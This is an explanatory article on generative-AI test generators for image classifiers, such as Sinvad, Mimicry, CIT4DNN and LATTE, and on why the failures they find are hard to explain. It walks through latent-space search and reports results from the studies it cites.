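# Generative AI test generators for deep learning models and their limits in explaining failures

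## What a test generator does and what explaining a failure means

A test generator is a program that produces new inputs intended to make a deep learning model misbehave, that is, give an output other than the expected one. Deep learning models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights step by step until the network does well on a large set of examples. Developers then usually judge the network, called the model under test, by its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. Collecting and labelling these examples is expensive, and they rarely cover every kind of input the model will receive in use, so software engineers have looked for ways to generate more tests automatically. Most of their test generators target image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes, and the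 most advanced ones now use generative AI to synthesise the images.

### A misread digit

A network that reads handwritten digits can be trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. For each image, it outputs ten confidence scores, one per digit, and answers with the digit that scores highest. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows three images that count as misclassified by such a network. In the first, people see a 9, the digit the test generator was meant to produce. The second shows a legible digit, but no longer the intended one, and the third doesn't show a digit.

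Only the first case is clearly the network's mistake. In the second, the expected answer is wrong, so the network may have been right, and in the third there is no right answer.

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as correct. For an image from MNIST, the oracle is the label that comes with it. A newly made image has no label, so test generators start from a seed, an input with a known label that the model under test already handles correctly, and change it a little. This method relies on the assumption that the changed image still belongs to the seed's class, a property called label preservation.

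The third image is not valid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if human experts recognise it as part of the task's domain and can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Traditional software often checks validity itself. For example, a square-root function should raise an exception when given a negative number. But a neural network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will return the name of an animal.

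A 28 by 28 image with 256 levels of grey can take 256^784 forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Only a tiny fraction of them look like handwriting, so a generator has many ways to produce an invalid image. A valid image need not be realistic, though. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look thoroughly unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. The number of generated failures that are both valid and label-preserving varies a good deal with the generator and the dataset, and people have to look at the images to count them.

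### Pixels, control points and latent vectors

The simplest way to make a test is to edit pixels. DeepXplore, an early generator, adds a small patch of random pixels, changes the brightness of the whole image or alters random squares of it. DLFuzz adds noise. Both need a labelled seed and access to the activity of the network's internal units, which they use to steer the edits. Neither needs a description of what a digit is, but without one they stay close to the seeds. They can smudge or dim a 5, but they do not produce a 5 in somebody else's handwriting. Riccio and Tonella consider such tests more useful for security, where an attacker might tamper with an image, than for checking ordinary operation, since a working camera seldom produces these corruptions. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) similarly distinguish robustness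 testing, which stresses a model with changes that preserve meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for new valid inputs. They consider pixel editing mainly useful for robustness testing.

A test generator can instead edit a description of the input. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that converts each digit into a drawing made of Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a start point, an end point and control points in between. DeepJanus shifts one of those points slightly and redraws the digit as a 28 by 28 pixel image. The strokes stay smooth, so the result still looks handwritten. The same method works for roads in a driving simulator, where the control points lie along the centre line.

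DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar images that straddle the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's preferred class changes. It copies a seed image, alters one of the two copies, and evolves a population of such pairs over many rounds, keeping and varying the best. For each image it computes a margin, which is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If the product of a pair's two margins is negative, the network reads one image correctly and misreads the other, so the pair straddles the boundary. A second score favours pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the pairs already in the archive, so that the search spreads out along the boundary instead of repeatedly finding the same weak spot.

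The failures a test generator finds can help show how good a network is. Riccio and Tonella trained the same digit-recognition network twice, changing only the learning rate, which sets how large a correction each training step makes to the weights. The well-trained version reached 99.11% accuracy on the test set and the badly trained one 84.34%. Crowdworkers then looked at 90 misread images from each network. They recognised the intended digit in 82 of the weak network's images and 69 of the strong network's, and were much less sure of their answers on the strong network's. The better network therefore started to fail on images that people also found harder to read. The contrast was sharper for a simulated self-driving car. Only one of the 142 roads on which the well-trained car left its lane met the American guidelines on how tightly a road may curve, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly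 trained car. When DLFuzz was given the same digits, the distance between its failing images and a standard digit did not distinguish the good network from the bad one.

All this requires a workable description of the input. Such descriptions exist for digits and roads, but *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is typically none for a large and varied collection of photographs such as ImageNet.

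Generative models fill that gap by learning the description from data. A generative model converts a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The space of all such vectors is its latent space. A test generator changes the numbers, and the model converts them into a new image. Sinvad, for example, adds a random amount to a single number in the vector. Small changes like this can alter the style, pose or colour of what the image shows, and the result can be far from any image in the original dataset. The method needs a generative model trained on suitable data, and it inherits that model's flaws. Another drawback is that nobody knows beforehand what a given number in a latent vector does, whereas a control point in DeepJanus has a known place in a known stroke.

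### From vector to image

Three types of generative model dominate this work, and they differ in where the vector comes from and in what happens to it.

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and outputs the means and variances of a probability distribution over latent vectors. The decoder turns a vector drawn at random from that distribution into an image. Training penalises both the difference between the original image and its reconstruction, and the distance between the encoder's distribution and a simple standard one, usually a bell curve in every dimension. The random draw and the second penalty together make the latent space smooth, so that neighbouring vectors decode into similar images. The encoder is useful for testing because it lets a test generator start from a labelled photograph, encode it, change the resulting vector slightly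 and decode it. However, the generated images tend to be blurry.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write the contest as one quantity:

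average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random vectors z

Here G is the generator and D the discriminator. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it, which pushes G towards producing images that D cannot tell from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images. These are often more realistic than a variational autoencoder's, but the training is unstable and sometimes ends with a generator that produces only a few kinds of image. A standard GAN also has no encoder, so the seed is a random vector without a label. A conditional GAN works around this by taking the desired class, such as the digit 5, as an extra input, though the image it produces is not guaranteed to belong to that class.

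A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds noise to real images until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. Lai and colleagues describe generation as refinement from coarse to fine, with the broad structure appearing before the details. Stable Diffusion, the diffusion model that Maryam and colleagues built into a test generator, also takes a text prompt. One component turns the prompt into numbers, another uses them to guide the removal of noise from a latent vector, and a decoder converts the resulting vector into an image. The test generator changes the initial latent vector, and the prompt supplies the expected label.

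These differences affect how much computation a search needs. For MNIST digits, Maryam and colleagues used latent vectors of 100 numbers for the GAN, 400 for the variational autoencoder and 16,384 for the diffusion model, the last being about twenty times the number of pixels in the digit classifier's input. Generating one image took 0.27 milliseconds with the variational autoencoder and 961 milliseconds with the diffusion model. A search that generates 6,000 images one after another would therefore take under two seconds with the variational autoencoder and more than an hour and a half with the diffusion model.

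### What counts as the cause

Suppose the digit network reads a 5 as a 9, and the upper stroke of this 5 curls round until it nearly closes into a loop. One could explain the failure by saying that the curled stroke changed the output from 5 to 9, that the network tends to fail on 5s with loops, or that somebody set the learning rate too low. People who write about testing use the word "cause" for all three, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

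To show that the changed feature, here the closed loop, flipped the output, a tester needs two images that differ only in the loop, one that the network classifies as a 5 and one that it classifies as a 9. People must also still see a 5 in both. If closing the loop has turned the digit into a real 9, the loop did flip the output, but 9 is the correct output.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, makes the idea precise with a toy classifier that has four yes-or-no features. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 gets the label 0. Switching the first feature alone changes the label to 1, so the value of that feature is a counterfactual cause. Switching the second feature alone has no effect, but switching it together with the third and fourth changes the label. Because switching the third and fourth without the second has no effect, the second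 feature is also a cause, though a weaker one. Bertossi grades such causes by their responsibility, 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed alongside the cause to change the label. The first feature scores 1, and the second scores 1/3 if no smaller set of accompanying changes would work.

An explanation of this sort holds for one input and may not hold for others. It also doesn't have to be in terms that people use. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a brain scan in which a classifier misses a tumour. The method looks for roughly the smallest change, to the fewest pixels, that makes the classifier output "tumour". The result is good evidence about which pixels matter, but a doctor may not be able to name what changed.

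A shared trait is a claim about many inputs, and it needs a comparison. If nine in ten misread 5s have a loop, that means little until somebody counts the loops among the 5s that the network reads correctly. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) computes this type of figure by matching images with words for their content and estimating, for each word, how likely the model under test is to fail when that content is present. The result is an association, which may not identify the cause. For example, loops might go together with thin pen strokes, and the strokes might be causing the errors.

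Some authors go further and treat a group of similar failures as the mark of one underlying fault. Grouping failures is useful because, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out, one fault can make many inputs fail, so a raw count of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults. But they also call the faults behind different groups distinct root causes, and similarity alone doesn't show that. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) more carefully calls the common characteristics of a group "plausible causes" and openly states its assumption that different groups come from distinct problems in the network.

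A defect lies in the model or its training, not in the input, and a network can be faulty even when its code has no bugs. To identify such defects, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed 1,059 discussions and code changes by programmers and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). Their list includes too few or too many layers, an unsuitable loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise), wrong labels, and training data in which some classes hardly appear.

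Bertossi uses a circuit of two gates to illustrate the difference between explaining an output and finding a defect. An AND gate combines inputs a and b, and an OR gate combines the result with input c. With a and c on and b off, the output should be on, but it is off. Since c alone should turn the OR gate on, the OR gate must be faulty, whatever the AND gate does. This reasoning depends on knowing what each gate is supposed to do, and a trained network has no such specification for its individual units.

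Evidence for a defect has to come from changing the suspected part, retraining the network and seeing whether the failures go away. Retraining once is not enough, because results vary by chance from run to run. Even a successful repair may not single out one defect, because different repairs can fix the same network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that try to locate defects. Measured against the known repairs, the best existing tool found on average 31% of the defects. The study then searched for alternative repairs that worked as well or better, and counting those too raised the best figure to 61%.

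Records of real defects are uncertain in the same way. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) classifies each defect by comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, so the recorded defect is whatever somebody happened to change. One digit-recognition network listed in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) has more than one recorded defect, including a wrong activation function (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output) and a poorly chosen learning rate.

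The tools that Kim and colleagues compared monitor the training run or inspect the program. GPT-4, which did much better than the older tools and found 91% of the defects on average, also worked from the faulty program. None of them starts from a failing input, such as a misread 5. Riccio and Tonella knew that the learning rate caused their weak network's failures because they had set it themselves. A tester with only the 90 failing digits could not have worked out from them that the learning rate was the cause.

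### Control over the answer, control over the input

Like "cause", "control" is ambiguous. Test generators built on generative models are often said to offer control, which may mean control over which wrong answer the model under test gives or over which input feature varies.

DeepJanus searches for digits that the network misreads, whatever the wrong answer is. Mimicry, which Weißl and colleagues built on StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent space separates coarse features from fine ones, targets a specific wrong answer. If the network gives its highest score for an image to 5 and its second-highest to 6, Mimicry blends the latent vector of the 5 with that of a 6 and searches for the mixture at which the two scores are equal. According to Merabishvili and colleagues, a targeted search like this usually needs fewer samples than an untargeted one because it only has to explore the region between two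 classes.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) shows why a tester would want control over the input. It uses the example of a classifier that detects whether a face wears glasses. The glasses are a task-relevant feature, because adding or removing them changes the correct answer. Eyebrows and sunlight are irrelevant to the correct answer, yet changing features like these lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes flipped its answer. An irrelevant feature that affects the output is called a spurious feature. To check whether sunlight is one, a tester needs to change the sunlight on a face while keeping the glasses, pose and expression the same.

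That requires disentanglement, the degree to which each latent coordinate changes only one meaningful feature. Chen and colleagues find that conventional GANs and diffusion models lack it, so a single small latent change can alter the lighting, texture and object together.

A test generator can control which misclassification it aims for without controlling which features change, and vice versa. Blending an image of a 5 towards a 6 fixes the target mistake in advance, but the slant, stroke width and loop may all change along the way. Thickening the strokes of a 5 and changing nothing else isolates one feature, but the network may then classify the image as a 3, a 6 or still a 5. A claim about the effect of changing a feature requires two images that differ only in that feature, and of these two methods, only thickening the strokes provides them.

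## Searching the latent spaces of autoencoders and GANs

Blending a 5 towards a 6 and thickening the strokes of a 5 are changes that a tester chooses in advance. The simplest searches of a latent space instead change the latent vector at random and keep the changes that bring the model under test closer to a mistake.

### One round of a genetic search

Maryam and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a GAN or a diffusion model. It keeps a population of latent vectors, and in each round it drops the worst and breeds replacements from the rest.

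For a variational autoencoder, the seed is an encoded test image; for a GAN or a diffusion model, it is a random vector with a class or prompt. The program first turns the seed into an image and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the search stops.

Otherwise the program makes 25 mutated copies of the seed. Mutation adds a little noise to every coordinate:

z′ = z + εδ

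Here z is the latent vector, ε contains one random number per coordinate, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and δ is the step size. To choose δ, Maryam and colleagues generated 1,000 seeds for each generative model, measured the range of values in them, and divided that range by 10,000 for a small step or by 1,000 for a large one.

The generative model then turns each vector into an image, and the program scores the image by its fitness:

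fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

This is the margin that DeepJanus uses, and the search tries to push it below zero.

A toy version shows how a round works. Suppose that latent vectors have only four coordinates, that the population is four, and that the best two survive. The seed is (0.50, −1.00, 0.20, 2.90), which decodes into a 5, and δ is 0.1. The classifier gives this image a confidence of 0.80 for 5 and 0.15 for 6, so the seed's fitness is 0.65. If the noise for the first copy is (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.3), the copy becomes (0.60, −1.05, 0.40, 2.93). Three more random draws complete the population:

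| Copy | Latent vector | Confidence in 5 | Highest other | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, −1.05, 0.40, 2.93) | 0.70 | 0.20 (for 6) | 0.50 |
| B | (0.42, −0.88, 0.21, 2.95) | 0.62 | 0.30 (for 6) | 0.32 |
| C | (0.47, −1.10, 0.15, 2.84) | 0.83 | 0.10 (for 3) | 0.73 |
| D | (0.55, −0.93, 0.08, 2.90) | 0.79 | 0.14 (for 6) | 0.65 |

A and B survive. The best fitness has dropped from 0.65 to 0.32, so δ stays at 0.1. If the best fitness had not changed, the program would have doubled δ to let the search escape a dead end, then reset it to 0.1 after the next improvement.

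The program then performs crossover. It cuts A and B at the same random point, here the middle, and joins the first half of A to the second half of B, which gives (0.60, −1.05, 0.21, 2.95). It also mutates this child, which becomes (0.65, −1.15, 0.31, 3.07) with the noise (0.5, −1.0, 1.0, 1.2).

In the last step, the program clamps latent values to the range seen while the generative model was training. If that range was −3.00 to 3.00, the program changes 3.07 to 3.00. The model was not trained on values outside this range, and the images it generates from them tend to be malformed.

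The program breeds a second child in the same way, and the two children join A and B for the next round. Suppose the first child's image scores 0.47 for 6 and 0.41 for 5. Its fitness is −0.06, so the program returns the image and stops. The real version keeps the ten best vectors in each round, breeds fifteen children and stops after at most 250 rounds.

The tester gets one image that the classifier no longer assigns to the expected class, and the number of rounds it took to find. All four coordinates differ from the seed's. Restoring them one at a time could show which ones the wrong answer depends on, but the algorithm doesn't do this. The tester also didn't choose the 6, because the fitness function uses whichever wrong class scores highest in each round, and that class can change. No step checks that the final image still shows a 5, so Maryam and colleagues also had people look at the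 results.

### Sinvad and the nearest misread image

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) had already searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder. To show that the choice of search space matters, they first looked for images that would produce a chosen amount of "surprise" in a digit classifier. Surprise measures how unusual the activity of the classifier's internal units is compared with their activity on the training data. Searching over pixels reached the target with an image that looked like static, while searching over latent coordinates reached it with one that looked like a digit.

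To find misclassifications, Sinvad uses a genetic algorithm that minimizes a different score from the one above. The score is infinite as long as the classifier's answer stays the same. Once the answer changes, the score is the distance between the image's latent vector and the seed's. Since the score doesn't measure how close an image is to being misclassified, the first random changes have to be big enough to cause a misclassification. Sinvad adds noise from a standard normal distribution to every coordinate, which is about as large as the normal spread of the latent space. It then searches back towards the seed. The genetic search of Maryam and colleagues starts near the seed and stops at the first misclassified image, while Sinvad looks for the one closest to the seed.

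In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) added a step that resets randomly chosen coordinates to their values in the seed, so that later mutations concentrate on the coordinates with the most impact. They introduced it because it made the search much faster.

Sinvad's images end up close to the decision boundary. The classifier's top two confidence scores differed by an average of 0.9957 on ordinary MNIST test images, but only 0.0638 on Sinvad's images. For a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the average gap fell from 0.1953 to 0.0423.

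Kang and colleagues also measured how confusing people found the images. They used Sinvad to make a borderline image from each of 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters, then used two standard attacks that add noise to pixels to make images on the same boundary. About 300 crowdworkers per dataset rated, from one to five, how much each image resembled its original class and the other class. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image rated the same for both classes gets the maximum score of 5. Among the images made from the same original, Sinvad's was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters.

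Static would also get a high confusion score, since it looks equally unlike both classes. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for Sinvad's digits and 6.24 for real ones, whereas static rated 1 for both classes would get 2.

Kang and colleagues wanted the images to be confusing. They reasoned that a search through pixels can fool a network with noise that people ignore, but a search confined to realistic images can fool a good network only with images that also confuse people. The study supports their claim that Sinvad stays among recognisable images. However, the confusion makes the failures harder to use. If people can't decide whether an image is a 7 or a 9, a network that switches from 7 to 9 hasn't clearly made a mistake.

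In another experiment, Kang and colleagues mixed up some of the training labels between pairs of classes that the classifier rarely confuses, such as 0 and 1. They trained a new network for each proportion of mixed labels and measured how often Sinvad could turn an image of one class into something the network assigned to the other. On MNIST, with up to 10% of the labels mixed, the rise in this success rate had a correlation of 0.877 with the proportion of mixed labels, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on the normal test set. Sinvad's success rate was therefore the better early sign of the mislabelling, but it had to be measured over many attempts, since no individual image showed that labels had been mixed up. It also had to be compared with the rate for a cleanly trained network, because a high rate can simply mean that two classes look alike, as 4 and 9 do.

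Sinvad gives the tester an image near the decision boundary and the seed image it came from. The search changes the seed's latent coordinates as little as it can, but those coordinates are unnamed numbers. In 2020, Kang and colleagues suggested looking for patterns across many such images. They had used Sinvad to find images of house numbers that two networks read differently, and noted that if many had grey backgrounds, one of the networks might have trouble with grey backgrounds. They called the results far from conclusive.

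### Covering rare combinations

A search for failures can return repeatedly to the same part of the latent space. CIT4DNN, which Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) presented in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, instead tries to cover the latent space systematically and generates its images without using the model under test.

The method comes from software testing. A program with many settings has too many combinations to test, so testers make sure that every combination of values for any two or three settings appears in at least one test. Dola and colleagues treat latent coordinates as the settings and divide each coordinate's range into intervals that are equally likely under the bell curve. They illustrate this with handwritten zeros that vary only in slant and stroke thickness, with ten intervals for each. Ten images are enough to include every slant and every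 thickness once, but including every pair takes 100.

The saving is much greater in a real latent space. The autoencoder for MNIST had nine useful coordinates, and Dola and colleagues divided each into 20 intervals, giving 20^9, or 512 billion, full combinations. There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine coordinates, and each has 8,000 combinations of intervals. Only these 672,000 combinations of three need to occur, and each image contains 84 of them. CIT4DNN needed 14,658 images to include every combination of three that was possible within the central 99% of the distribution.

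CIT4DNN can also generate only rare inputs. When every coordinate follows a bell curve, most random vectors lie at roughly the same distance from the centre of the latent space, and vectors much nearer or further out are rare. CIT4DNN turns the desired degree of rarity into a minimum and maximum distance, and a constraint solver moves any vector outside this range into it. Filtering a random sample for rare vectors takes far longer. For the rarest region that Dola and colleagues tested on MNIST, an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion vectors, of which 158,000 were rare enough, and these covered only 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 images in 74 seconds.

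These images don't start from a seed, so they have no expected label. Dola and colleagues therefore gave each image to two networks trained on the same data and counted a fault whenever the two disagreed. On MNIST, the networks disagreed on 5% of the ordinary images and 20% of the rarest ones. The disagreement rate rose from 19% to 25% for photographed house numbers and from 24% to 27% for pictures of clothing. For images from a driving simulator, it stayed at 6%.

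*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN concentrates on rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, and that rare inputs may not expose any. This objection fits the results on driving images but not those on digits. CIT4DNN also compared well with Sinvad, which does search for failures. On ordinary MNIST vectors, Sinvad found 842 disagreements in five hours and CIT4DNN found 671. But CIT4DNN can create a new set of tests with almost no extra computation by shuffling the columns of its list of combinations, and with two sets it found 1,339 disagreements after 50 seconds of test generation.

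A more serious problem is that a disagreement between networks doesn't mean that either is wrong unless the image has a clear label. Dola and colleagues checked the realism of their images only for the central 99% of the distribution, and they expected images from too far from the center to stop resembling the training data. Some of the extra disagreements among rare digits may therefore come from illegible images.

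The tester ends up with a set of images whose coverage of the latent space is known, and a list of those on which the two networks disagree. The variation is more orderly than in a genetic search because the tester knows which interval every coordinate was in. The tester could easily count which intervals appear most often among the disagreements. Somebody would still have to look at the images to find out what an interval represents, and it might not correspond to any single visual feature.

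### From Z to W in StyleGAN

Sinvad adds noise to a single undivided latent vector, which Weißl and colleagues think severely limits its control over what it generates. They chose StyleGAN for Mimicry because StyleGAN divides the vector into parts.

An ordinary GAN feeds a random vector directly into its generator. StyleGAN first passes this vector, z, through a small mapping network that converts it into an intermediate vector, w. A synthesis network then builds the image from w, layer by layer. The spaces of possible z and w vectors are called Z and W, respectively. Weißl and colleagues used a conditional version of StyleGAN, in which the mapping network also takes a class, such as "5".

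Changes to z can have erratic effects on the image. W is easier to work with, partly because each layer of the synthesis network receives w separately. In StyleGAN2, a later version of the model, the first three layers tend to control coarse features such as overall shape and perspective. The next four influence textures and finer structure, and the remaining layers affect mostly colour. Feeding a white truck's w vector to the last layers and a blue car's to all the others should produce a car of much the same shape in different colours.

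StyleGAN learns this division without shape or colour labels. However, its layers separate features by scale rather than individually. The coarse layers control both the car's outline and the viewing angle, and the colour layers can affect both the car and the road.

### Blending towards the runner-up

Mimicry starts by asking StyleGAN for an image of a chosen class, say 5, and draws again if the classifier doesn't read it as a 5. If the classifier's second choice is 6, Mimicry then generates a 6 and blends the two vectors:

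w′ = κw0 + (1 − κ)wg

w0 is the vector of the 5, wg is the vector of the 6, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each layer has its own κ. With κ = 0.9 for a coarse layer and 0.2 for a colour layer, the blend is 90% w0 in the coarse layer and 80% wg in the colour layer. The two vectors stay fixed during a blend, and the search looks for the best list of weights.

It begins with random lists and improves them with a genetic algorithm that balances two objectives. The first is that the classifier should be torn between the two classes. With one rival class, Mimicry minimises

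|p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2)

where p1 is the confidence in the original class and p2 is the confidence in the rival. Confidences of 0.80 and 0.10 give 0.78, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. The second objective rewards lists of weights that differ from those already found. The difference concerns the weights alone, so two lists can count as different even if their images look similar.

Mimicry can switch its target to another class if that class becomes the stronger rival during the search, which helps when the boundary with the first rival is hard to reach.

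Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad on five datasets, and with DeepJanus on the three for which DeepJanus has a usable description of the input. They used ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly fish and birds. Each test generator could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per image.

Mimicry's images were generally the closest to an exact tie between two classes, though its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was small enough to be due to chance. The statistical tests only partly support the claim in the results summary that Mimicry also had significantly better label coverage, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the possible rival classes. Its advantage over Sinvad was significant only for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Its advantage over DeepJanus was significant only for house numbers. Mimicry was also much slower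 than Sinvad, taking 79 seconds for 15,000 steps on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, compared with about 3 and 8 seconds for Sinvad.

The clearest difference is in the escape ratio, the share of generated images for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two. For example, an image that started as a hen has escaped if the top two classes are now ostrich and stingray. It may be on the boundary between those two classes, but it isn't on a boundary of the hen class. On ImageNet, 7% of Mimicry's images escaped, compared with 59% of Sinvad's.

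Weißl and colleagues also showed ten images per method and dataset to about 20 people each and asked them to select every class they recognised. Each pair of figures in the table lists Mimicry first and Sinvad second.

| Dataset | Escape ratio | People saw the original class | People saw the rival class | People saw any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 / 0.01 | 46% / 36% | 42% / 27% | 97% / 79% |
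| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0 / 0.05 | 42% / 27% | 28% / 21% | 94% / 76% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 / 0.23 | 24% / 13% | 33% / 23% | 87% / 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 0.30 | 47% / 26% | 9% / 12% | 80% / 59% |
| ImageNet | 0.07 / 0.59 | 19% / 24% | 6% / 6% | 71% / 71% |

The ImageNet row shows that the classifier and the viewers can disagree widely. By the escape ratio, which depends only on the classifier's scores, almost all of Mimicry's images stayed close to their original class. But people recognised the original or the rival class only 25% of the time, against 31% for Sinvad. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs an existing photograph, leaving enough of the fish for people to recognise, whereas Mimicry combines two classes into a new image that may look like neither. These percentages are rough because they come from ten images per method.

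The comparison is also between complete tools, not just their search methods. Mimicry generated its images with StyleGAN, while Sinvad used a variational autoencoder, which struggles with detailed photographs. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sinvad also kept shrinking its mutations when they didn't work and stopped early, with most of its queries unused. These differences probably account for some of the gap in escape ratios.

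Mimicry is designed to find ambiguous inputs near a classifier's decision boundary. On MNIST, 46% of viewers' answers named the original digit and 42% named the rival, so the tool achieved its aim. This ambiguity is a drawback for a tester who wants to count mistakes. Weißl and colleagues say that a boundary input may be classified correctly or incorrectly, and if people are split between 5 and 6, a tester can't say the classifier failed by choosing 6. Such an image is more useful for seeing where the classifier's boundary lies and whether people would put it in the same place.

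The tester gets the blended image, the two original images and a weight for every layer. This is more information than Sinvad provides, since the weights show whether the blend took mostly coarse or mostly fine features from the rival. But moving a layer towards the 6 brings in all the differences at that layer's scale. The weights also depend on how the search was set up. With an objective that rewards new lists of weights, the weights on CIFAR-10 gathered near the extremes, so the search came closer to swapping whole layers than to blending them. When Weißl and colleagues removed that objective, the weights spread out much more evenly. The weights may therefore reflect the search rather than what the classifier is sensitive to.

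### One step towards another image

Mimicry queries the classifier thousands of times to find the right blend. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, which also moves an image towards another class, but in a single step of fixed length.

LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a type of autoencoder with a fixed codebook of latent vectors. Duan and colleagues used a codebook of 512 entries. The encoder turns an image into a set of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry. The decoder builds the image from those entries, so it only receives vectors it was trained on.

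To make a test, LATTE encodes a seed image, such as a 5, and an anchor image from a different class, such as a 9. It divides the line between the two encodings into ten equal segments and moves the seed three segments towards the anchor. If one of the seed's vectors is (1.0, 2.0) and the matching vector of the anchor is (3.0, −2.0), the result is (1.6, 0.8). The quantiser replaces this with the nearest codebook entry, which might be (1.5, 1.0), and the decoder turns all the replaced vectors back into an image. The image changes in jumps because a vector returns to its original entry unless it has moved far enough to be nearer to a different one.

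In the main experiment, Duan and colleagues took 100 seeds that the classifier had classified correctly and paired each with 10,000 anchors, choosing the anchor's class at random from the other classes. A test counted as a failure if the classifier's prediction differed from its prediction for the original seed. Sinvad and Mimicry used the same seeds and the same number of tests.

LATTE reported the most failures on all six networks. For one of the MNIST networks, it reported 2,982, Mimicry 2,451 and Sinvad 322. For ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the counts were 6,284, 5,429 and 815. LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, Mimicry for 98% or 99%, and Sinvad for 29% to 44%. LATTE was also the fastest, because its tests don't depend on each other and the generative model can process them in large batches. It took about 9 seconds to run 10,000 MNIST tests, while Mimicry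 took 38.

Failure counts are a slightly unfair way to judge Mimicry, which aims for a tie between two classes and doesn't need the classifier's answer to change. Duan and colleagues also note that they compared whole tools, each with its own generative model.

LATTE's failures were also more diverse. Duan and colleagues counted the different wrong labels that each seed produced, and LATTE had the highest average per seed on every dataset. This fits its method of moving each seed towards every other class in turn, whereas Mimicry aims for the nearest rival class. But the anchor doesn't determine the wrong label. When a 5 is moved towards a 9, any label other than 5 counts as a failure, whether it is 9, 3 or something else.

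LATTE also did better than CIT4DNN when Duan and colleagues counted disagreements between two networks instead. Out of 10,000 images, LATTE found 2,756 disagreements on MNIST and CIT4DNN found 718. On house numbers, LATTE found 4,991 and CIT4DNN found 2,463.

Many of these failures would mean little if the images had drifted far from their seeds. Duan and colleagues measured drift with DINOv2, a network trained to summarise the visual content of images as lists of numbers. They compared each test's summary with its seed's, with 0 meaning that the two point in the same direction. On MNIST, the average drift was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for Sinvad and 0.159 for Mimicry. On ImageNet, it was 0.066, 0.093 and 0.114 respectively. Drift varied between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each method, so the distributions overlap.

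Longer steps produced more failures but also more drift. On MNIST, drift reached about 0.29 at five segments, and past the halfway point the images looked more and more like the anchor. Duan and colleagues chose three segments because the number of failures grew more slowly from about that point.

None of these figures shows that the classifier was wrong. The oracle detects when the classifier's answer changes but doesn't check whether the correct label has stayed the same. A 4 that has moved three-tenths of the way to a 9 may have become a 9. Low average drift makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a short stroke across the top of an open 4 can turn it into a 9 while most of the image stays the same. Duan and colleagues did not ask people to label the images, and they describe the changed answers as signs of unstable decisions, not as definite errors.

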